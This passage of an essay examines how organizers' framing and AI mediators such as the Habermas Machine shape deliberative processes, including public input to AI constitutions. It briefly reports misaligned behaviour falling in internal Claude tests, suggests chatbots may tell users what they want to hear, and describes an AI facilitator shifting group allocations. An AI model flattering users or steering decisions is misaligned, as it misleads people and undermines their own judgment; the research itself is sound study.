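Both companies now rely on much longer documents than the 2023 constitutions, and their staff have the final say. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says that public feedback, including from its efforts to gather democratic input, has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. It does not separate the effect of those efforts from the effects of feedback forms and published criticism.

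Anthropic published a new constitution on January 21, 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and character they hope Claude will have. They thank dozens of staff, several Claude models and 17 outside commenters, including a bishop and several researchers, in the acknowledgements, but do not mention a public sample. Earlier public input may still have influenced the document.

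In March 2026, Anthropic published an interview study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says they lived in 159 countries. Open questions let people raise concerns that a list of proposals might omit. But the participants were users rather than a cross-section of the public, and Anthropic's researchers decide what a hope or fear implies for the model. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team behind the study uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour.

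Anthropic has also held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says these conversations "might inform" the constitution. One session led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments during a task, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests. Invited experts can evidently contribute ideas that a vote on short statements would be unlikely to produce. However, they are not a mini-public, and Anthropic chose the first topic, how to form an AI system's moral character. It plans to discuss the distribution of power with later groups.

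People outside the company have questioned that way of defining the issue. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* examines the harms of treating an AI system as something close to a person and recommends basing the constitution's ethical terms on human rights law. In 2023, participants voted on a related seed statement that the AI should not act as if it had a human-like identity. The final list excluded that statement but included a rule that the AI should identify itself as an AI.

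## Does an AI mediator bring a frame of its own?

In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, people merged and reworded the statements participants had written. Language models can now do this work, as well as moderate discussions and draft statements on a group's behalf. Participants may then see one another's views mostly in a model's wording.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher who hoped that the better argument would win. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 UK residents. Participants never talk to each other. A group of about five spends roughly 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

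1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and, usually, reasons for it.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate group statements based on these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks a winner from the predictions. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 to get several statements to show the group.
4. Participants rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
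5. Each person privately writes a critique of the favourite. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, which participants rank again.
6. Participants choose between the winning original statement and the winning revision.

Both models had learned from the ratings and rankings of earlier participants, so the system looks for wording that a group will endorse.

To compare the AI mediator with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critiques. The AI's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more when the researchers adjusted for length. In other groups, participants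 preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

The process also brought people's positions closer together. The gap between the majority's and the minority's share of a group grew by about eight percentage points. It did not change in another 75 groups, whose members read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement.

This finding and Druckman's, that reading the opposite frame nearly removed the framing effect, can both be true. Druckman measured whether answers depended on the wording, while Tessler and colleagues measured whether group members agreed. Their result does mean the group statement influenced people in a way the raw opinions did not, so its wording matters. The same is probably true of a statement written by a person, since groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's version.

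A language model had also drafted the questions, writing 10,000 from 175 examples. The researchers reviewed the drafts and kept about 5,500.

### What the check on minority views covers

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the statements neglected people in the minority. They used software to turn each text into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured where the text fell between agreement and disagreement with the proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

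This is good evidence that the system does not ignore people who disagree with the majority. It is much weaker evidence about frames. Suppose four members of a group support street cameras, and the fifth objects that the council could follow residents around town. The system might write either of these statements:

- "We support cameras, provided the council first shows that they reduce burglary."
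- "We support cameras, provided the council cannot use them to follow residents."

Both express qualified support, so they would fall at about the same point on the line. But the first replaces an objection about privacy with a doubt about effectiveness. The fifth member can object to this in the critique, which the reader of a booklet usually can't do. However, the revision still has to win a vote among the other four members, who may care mostly about burglary.

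The researchers' check for political bias has the same limit. They held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Support for making asylum easier, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. The assembly had no expert witnesses, so they cannot explain the shift. Groups whose statements leaned further towards a position did not move towards it significantly more than other groups, but the estimate was positive and imprecise. The check also covered only which side the statements leaned to, not the reasons they gave.

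Critics object to the system's goal too. *AI can help humans find common ground* measures success by endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured towards it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it is fair to everyone. This is possible, but rewarding endorsement does not specifically reward preserving a disagreement about what the issue is.

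### From five people to a thousand

Two years later, several of the same researchers set out the risks in more detail in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the original system had no mechanism to make its candidate statements representative and only avoided duplicates. They would like candidates to "explore different framings and compromises". Generating the candidates may be the most important stage for framing, because if none of them mentions privacy, even perfect predictions of people's rankings cannot add it.

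The predictions can also be wrong, for instance when people write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. The paper suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct any errors. It also warns that people might misstate their opinions to influence the result, and that an AI assistant informing or coaching participants could be "cooking the books" by silencing minority views.

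All of this is harder to check with more participants. With a thousand opinions, the system might produce bland statements or include opinions that nobody expressed. The researchers propose splitting a thousand people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But a concern raised at only one table could be dropped in any of the three rounds of drafting. If it has an 80% chance of being kept in each round, it has about a 51% chance of reaching the final statement.

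In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lets people dispute a model's prediction of their view. An AI interviewed people for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions, and a model then selected excerpts for others to explore, prioritizing detailed personal experiences. In an experiment with 181 people, exploring these excerpts increased trust and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even when the decisions went against participants' preferences.

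But a preference for personal experience is also a frame. A higher minimum wage may look different in the story of a cleaner who cannot pay the rent than in a table of employment figures. The experiment did not vary how the model selected the excerpts, so people might have trusted a less fair selection just as much.

*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, since reading and replying takes participants' time. A representative would have to guess how the person it represents would react to a consideration they have never heard.

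### Who speaks and what gets dropped

The software that moderated Meta's forums intervenes much less. More than 30,000 people used this Stanford platform between 2018 and 2025. Gelauff and colleagues explain that it has no AI character that talks to the group. Participants join a queue and speak for up to 45 seconds at a time, and anyone who has been silent for about three minutes may get a private prompt. A group can vote to move on to the next topic. These rules apply equally to everyone, which may help people the group would otherwise talk over.

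Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Replacing the moderator with software therefore doesn't seem to change much by itself.

The platform's organizers also use AI before and after the discussion, when the risk of framing is probably greater. It can draft agendas for human experts to vet. It can also reduce the questions from all the groups to a short list for the expert panel, either by selecting participants' own questions or by writing new ones to represent clusters of similar questions. An objection that several tables share may make the short list, but one that only a single participant thought of, like the German woman's protest at Tomorrow's Europe, may not belong to any cluster.

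Summaries tend to lose unusual reasons. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models that summarized people's written opinions, and scored how well each summary represented each person on a scale from 0 to 1. On two questions with 1,000 opinions each, people with unusual reasoning scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average than others. For randomly chosen people, the difference was at most 0.002. One participant favoured tariffs because they restart conversations about race. A check that compared only support and opposition would count any summary that favoured tariffs as representing this person well.

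The gaps are small, and the scores came from another model trained on human ratings. That model's scores correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.48, so it may also have trouble with unusual opinions.

A facilitator that takes part in the conversation can influence the outcome directly. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants consistently preferred having it. One version of the facilitator reduced the share that went to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points. People can evidently like a facilitator that changes their decision, so their satisfaction is a poor test of its neutrality. The same limitation applies to *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), where participants felt as heard with an AI facilitator that had learned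 from experience as with an expert one, and the AI took about a quarter fewer turns.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of F for AI summaries. In the study, 2,004 people saw search results on debated health issues with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the benefit summary made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable and the harm summary made them 0.40 points less favorable. The difference between the two, F, was about 0.77 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. On support for related policies, F was about 0.40 points.

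A short AI summary can produce a framing effect, but the summaries that did so were one-sided, and people read them alone. An AI mediator that summarizes a group with mixed views should be more balanced, and participants can object to what it writes.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a mediator's summaries change which considerations people find important, as Druckman and Nelson did for news articles. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) could be adapted to test this. Before a group discussion, participants reflect in a dialogue with an AI, reflect without one, or watch a video. The researchers measure the quality of the discussion and changes in certainty, preparedness, understanding and empathy. They could also vary what the AI emphasizes and ask participants which considerations matter most.

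### Deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots

Chatbots also influence people outside organized discussions. To judge whether this influence is acceptable, Hewitt and colleagues compare it with the effect of deliberative polls. Their benchmark, DeliberationBench, uses 65 proposals from four American polls. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots supplied 36 of them, and three America in One Room polls supplied the other 29, on taxes, benefits, energy and voting.

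The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, and asked for their opinions before and after a conversation with the chatbot. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked about travel.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chatbot conversations. The association was statistically significant both for Meta's proposals and for the others, and the control group showed no sign of it. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

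On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

They argue that a match with the polls is an initial reason to consider a chatbot's influence acceptable. This holds only if the briefing materials did not cause the shift in the poll, and none of the four polls tested that by varying its briefing. For example, a proposal from Meta's forum that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it gained some support among Americans. Suppose a chatbot brought up advertising, which the proposal did not mention, and support fell. This would count as a mismatch even though the chatbot had told people something relevant,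 while a chatbot that talked only about better service might match the poll.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could sometimes influence people better than a poll does. They recommend investigating each large difference between the two, especially those that benefit the company behind the model. Matches between chatbot and poll deserve the same attention, because Meta made one of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, and also sponsored the forum that supplied more than half the proposals.

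Meta's sponsorship cannot explain the whole result, because the association also held for the America in One Room proposals. People in both settings may simply have learned the same facts, but they had also read the same proposals, so the comparison cannot show whether either group would have reached the same view if the proposals had been worded differently. The researchers sensibly advise against training models to match the polls, since such training could spread one briefing's frame to everyone who uses the chatbot.

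### When models help to set the rules for models

Using a model to run a process that decides how models should behave is somewhat circular. OpenAI's 2025 study partly did this by using an automated system to help turn people's disagreements with the Model Spec into proposed changes. Suppose participants write that chatbots should not act as friends to lonely people, and a model summarizes this as a wish for "safeguards in emotional support". Their objection to the product has become a request to make it safer, and the next model may be trained on a rule based on that summary.

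An AI mediator could also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. AI sceptics were especially reluctant. A citizens' assembly on AI that used an AI mediator could therefore lose many of the people most likely to question its premises.

A model is easier to test than a human facilitator, who can't hold the same conversation twice. Organizers can give the same opinions to several models, or to one model with different instructions, and compare which considerations appear in each summary. They can also show differently worded summaries to randomly chosen groups and measure F. These tests are becoming more affordable, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that the cost of running models at a given level of quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

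Comparing models will not reveal a frame that they all share, though, and the six in DeliberationBench moved opinion in much the same way. People also still have to check the summaries, because in the study of 18 summarizers, general-purpose models' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with human ratings. A hundred alternative summaries may cost very little to produce, but somebody has to read them alongside the original opinions and notice what is missing. Outsiders can do this only if organizers publish both those opinions and the instructions they gave the model. Anthropic published its participants' statements in 2023.

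## Which designs weaken or expose the organizers' frame?

Organizers can try to weaken their own frame, so that people would reach about the same judgment whichever reasonable briefing they received. They can also expose it by finding out how much the result would have changed under another briefing. A booklet on street cameras that covers both crime and privacy may weaken both frames, but organizers can't calculate F if everyone reads the same booklet. Having half the participants read about crime and half about privacy lets organizers calculate F, but doesn't in itself reduce it.

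Exposing the frame matters because most people who might rely on a mini-public's conclusions did not take part in it. Warren and Gastil, in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, point out that citizens have to trust others to make many decisions for them, often with little institutional help in judging whom to trust. A voter who knows that participants reached the same conclusion under two rival briefings has a good reason to trust that conclusion.

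Discussion does not neutralize a frame that all participants have seen, as Richards, Morrell and colleagues (2022) note in *Psychological Phenomena in Democratic Deliberation*, and everyone at a mini-public normally sees the organizers' frame. There is some evidence that mini-publics resist frames from politicians or the news when participants have seen different ones. But researchers sometimes write as if mini-publics had been shown to resist framing in general. For example, *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies on the use of personal data, states that mini-publics "are not easily manipulated by elite framing".

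### Which frames can a mini-public overcome?

In a chapter of the 2014 book *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, the political theorists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren accept that people need frames to discuss anything. But a frame can keep participants from hearing some reasons, however carefully they weigh the ones they do hear.

Calvert explains the harm more generally in a doctoral dissertation, *Politicizing deliberative democracy* (2013). Political language often bypasses people's capacity to judge for themselves, and whether it does so depends on how it shapes their reasoning, not on what the speaker intended. Calvert thinks it is unrealistic to ask people in politics to stop speaking strategically, and so looks for institutions that can limit the damage. For mini-publics, this favours designs that would work even if the organizers were not neutral.

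Calvert and Warren argue that mini-publics can help with three kinds of harmful frame. Polarizing frames divide people into opposing camps. Random selection helps because it brings in people with no party line to defend, and moderators can ask them to consider each other's reasons. Frames tied to a particular social group should weaken when members of that group have to explain their view to outsiders.

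Dominant frames, which nearly everyone takes for granted, are harder to overcome, because a randomly drawn group may contain nobody who sees the issue differently. The rival frame then has to come from a briefing or a witness.

### Two sides or several approaches?

Organizers can introduce rival frames by replacing the usual two-sided debate with a range of approaches. Public Agenda, an American research organization that has produced discussion guides of this kind for decades, tested the idea in 2008. *Beyond Debate* (Kadlec and Friedman, 2009) describes eight focus groups on Social Security, the American public pension system. Four read a pair of opposing arguments like those in a media debate. The other four read a short neutral introduction and three approaches to reform, each with its trade-offs.

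The three-approach groups asked more questions about how Social Security worked, acknowledged more hard choices and explored more solutions. The debate groups spoke more often in generalities about personal responsibility and freedom, complained about corruption and repeated themselves. Kadlec and Friedman call these results suggestive, since there were only eight groups. The groups also differed in more than the number of approaches, because only the three-approach groups received the background information.

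The way the researchers judged the discussions is also a problem. They quote one participant, who said that too many people were retiring for the number paying in, as an example of realism, and another, who thought the core of the matter was corruption on Wall Street, as an example of venting. The second participant, however, was offering a counterframe. The remark may have been wrong or lazy, but a study of whether people can escape a frame should not count leaving it as poor discussion.

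Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, ran a similar comparison on immigration with 76 students in eight groups. Four groups used a two-sided guide and four used a guide with three approaches. Some students had no experience of deliberation, some had taken a course that covered it, and some had trained as facilitators. The moderator did not know the purpose of the research and did little except make sure everyone could speak.

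In every group that used the two-sided frame, a student criticized it during the opening round. Many inexperienced students then placed themselves "in the middle" but made little progress from there. The trained facilitators tried to repair the frame. One suggested dropping both approaches and asking what the immigration system should look like. Another restated the approaches as law enforcement and incentives, and argued that the country needed both.

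Students with the three-approach guide used it to support arguments and find possible solutions. They rarely criticized it, and all four groups together made only two comments about missing topics or information. The guide may have been better, since it had statistics and charts, while the two-sided version included phrases such as "bleeding-heart liberals". But the frame of a polite, informative guide may also be harder to notice. This guide's title, "Who Gets to Come, Who Gets to Stay?", frames immigration as a question of admission and leaves aside, for example, why people leave their own countries.

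Both studies measured the quality of discussion but did not compare participants' policy judgments afterward, so we do not know whether presenting three approaches made those judgments less dependent on the organizers' choices. Two groups could each have a curious, practical discussion of three approaches and reach opposite conclusions because their guides contained different approaches. Presenting a range of approaches is therefore a promising way to weaken the organizers' frame, but it does not expose that frame to participants.

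### An experiment with rival briefings

The missing experiment would extend Druckman and Nelson's mixed-group design from short articles to full briefings. The closest precedent is probably by Price, Nir and Cappella, whose *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions* used whole group conversations, instead of individual reactions, as the unit of analysis in a framing experiment. For the town with the street cameras, organizers could proceed as follows:

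1. Recruit a random sample of residents. Ask them privately how much they support the cameras, from 0 to 100, and what they think the issue is mainly about.
2. Have people who see the cameras as a matter of crime write one briefing, and people who see them as a matter of privacy write another. Both briefings should be equally long, list the same options and include the same fact sheet. An advisory board checks them for accuracy.
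3. Randomly assign residents to the conditions in the table below.
4. Give all discussion groups the same amount of time. Moderators and experts should each work with both briefings, so that a persuasive expert does not help only one side.
5. Give everyone the same private questionnaire afterwards. It should ask about support, the importance of crime and privacy, and what the issue is mainly about. Repeat it a few months later.

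| Condition | People | Discussion groups |
|---|---|---|
| Read one briefing, no discussion | 250 for each briefing | none |
| Discuss with people who read the same briefing | 252 for each briefing | 42 |
| Discuss in mixed groups | 240 for each briefing | 40 |
| Read both briefings, no discussion | 250 for each order | none |

Organizers would calculate F separately for each condition. In the last condition, F compares people who read the crime briefing first with people who read the privacy briefing first.

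If F is about as large in same-frame groups as among people who read one briefing on their own, discussion has not reduced the effect of the organizers' frame. If F is much smaller in same-frame groups, participants are supplying the missing considerations themselves, which would strongly support the optimistic view. If F falls only in mixed groups, organizers should give members of the same group different briefings. And if reading both briefings on one's own works just as well, organizers could give everyone both.

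A small F in mixed groups could still mean that the stronger frame influenced participants more than the weaker one. Organizers should therefore check whether average support in the mixed groups lies between the averages of the two sets of same-frame groups or close to one of them.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and the two briefings produce an F of 20 without discussion. The organizers want an 80% chance of detecting that discussion halves F, at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison involves four sets of people: readers of each briefing, with and without same-frame discussion. If all their answers were independent, each set would need

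n = 4 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 10² = 196 people

But people who talk to each other influence one another's answers. Luskin and colleagues call the tendency of group members to become more alike homogenization. It means that 12 people from one group provide less information than 12 people who have never met. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of the group and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. For groups of 12 and a ρ of 0.05, the result is 1.55. Only the people who discuss need the correction, so each of the four sets needs about 98 × (1 + 1.55), or 250 people. That makes 21 discussion groups for each briefing. If ρ were 0.1, each set would need about 304 people, and each briefing 26 groups.

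The mixed groups are more efficient because readers of both briefings sit at the same table. Anything peculiar to that table, such as a very talkative member, tends to affect both sets of readers and so largely cancels out of F. Forty mixed groups would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between their F and the same-frame groups' F.

The whole experiment would be large but feasible, requiring about 2,000 people, 984 of them in discussions. In 2012, the American Institutes for Research ran a randomized trial of four discussion formats, ranging from one two-hour session to two and a half days. According to *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), 961 people took part in discussions and another 377 received only the reading materials. A similar trial could vary the briefing instead of the format.

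These numbers are a minimum, because some people will drop out and smaller effects require many more participants. To detect a fall in F from 10 to 5 points, organizers would need nearly 4,000 people in discussions. Shared sessions are also a problem. If all the groups with the privacy briefing question the experts in a single hall, one memorable answer could sway all of them, and the organizers could mistake its effect for the frame's. To avoid this, they would need to hold several sessions for each briefing or have the experts visit groups separately.

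Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, considers it impossible to run a realistic experiment that captures the full complexity of deliberative theory. An experiment on a weekend deliberation about cameras would not show what happens in an assembly that meets for nine months, requests its own evidence and negotiates with a government. It would still be far closer to a real mini-public than a six-minute conversation among students.

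### Rival organizers, chosen witnesses and an open first session

A town that cannot afford 82 discussion groups could have rival organizers run separate panels. A police association might hold one jury on the cameras and a civil liberties group another, each with its own question, briefing and witnesses. This follows Calvert's advice, since neither organizer has to be neutral. If both juries make the same recommendation, it is unlikely to depend on either side's framing.

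If they disagree, the cause is less clear. Assuming the same standard deviation and ρ as before, the difference between two juries of 24 that fill out the same questionnaire would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 points. Rival organizers may also differ in how well they recruit and moderate. Alberta's two climate panels, for example, reached different conclusions, but they also had different sponsors, tasks and lengths, so nobody can attribute the difference to framing.

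Separate juries are better at exposing a frame than at weakening it, because members of each jury still hear mainly one definition of the issue. To weaken it, the juries could exchange draft reports and question each other before their final vote. Organizers should collect private answers before the exchange as well as after it, or they will be unable to measure how the juries differed when each had heard mainly one definition.

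Organizers can also let participants choose some of the witnesses, as members of the French climate convention did. This can weaken the organizers' frame if participants know what the frame leaves out. But the students with the three-approach guide hardly mentioned any omissions, and people who have just read a booklet about crime may ask for another criminologist. Letting participants nominate witnesses before they read the briefing would probably help, as would a list of candidates that includes people who reject the briefing's definition of the problem. Organizers could test this by letting a random half of the groups choose witnesses.

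Participants could also spend a first session discussing what the question should be. The Kettering Foundation's *Naming and Framing Difficult Issues to Make Sound Decisions* (2011) recommends starting with the concerns people express in everyday language. In its example, a poor neighbourhood has had a series of burglaries. Some residents worry about safety, some see a connection with poverty, and some are concerned about young offenders. These concerns lead to three options: more protection from crime, economic revival and help for troubled youth. The question for the forum then becomes how to make the neighbourhood more livable, which does not presuppose that the answer is policing.

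The foundation also reports that people often rename the problem or add options once they start weighing trade-offs, so a single session at the start may be too early to settle the question. Barnes (2026), in *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation*, recommends different guiding questions for dialogue, deliberation and decision-making, which would give participants more than one chance to reconsider. Both publications draw largely on practical experience, and neither reports a test of whether its methods reduce F.

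An open first session cannot remove every outside frame, because residents may have learned from the news how to describe the problem. The Kettering Foundation observes that news organizations, professional groups and political leaders usually name problems first. The session also exposes a frame only if organizers compare groups that had an open session with groups that did not.

### Who chooses the rival frames?

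One objection to using rival frames is that somebody must choose them. An organizer who can bias one briefing can also bias two, perhaps by matching a strong briefing on crime with a weak one on privacy. A committee could choose the frames instead, but whoever appoints its members could bias that choice too.

No design is free of frames, but comparing two frames can be informative even if somebody chose them badly. If support is 70 percent after one accurate briefing and 50 percent after another, the result depends on the briefing, no matter who wrote the two versions. The council can publish both figures, and if it relies on one, it has to explain why.

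A small gap is more open to the objection, because an organizer could have chosen rival briefings that were unlikely to make a difference. The best protection is to let opponents of the original briefing write the alternative, since they have every reason to choose the one they think most likely to change people's minds. The organizers can also ask the public to nominate definitions, then publish the full list and choose some by lot.

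Drawing by lot makes it possible to say something about definitions nobody tested. Suppose a share q of the definitions on the list would move the result by more than 10 points compared with the original briefing. If organizers test k of them, and each test reliably detects such a change, the chance that they find none is approximately

(1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 0.45 and k at 5, the chance that no test shows a large change is about 5%. Five tests without a large change would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 45% of the listed definitions matter that much, which is not very reassuring. Twenty such tests would lower that limit to about 14%, but few organizers could afford them, because each additional briefing would need around 13 groups of 12 for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change.

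The calculation also covers only the definitions on the list, and every briefing on that list might assume that the council should decide, or that the town's streets have become less safe. The council could say that support for the cameras held up against the strongest objections its opponents had put forward, but not that it would hold up under every other way of seeing the issue.
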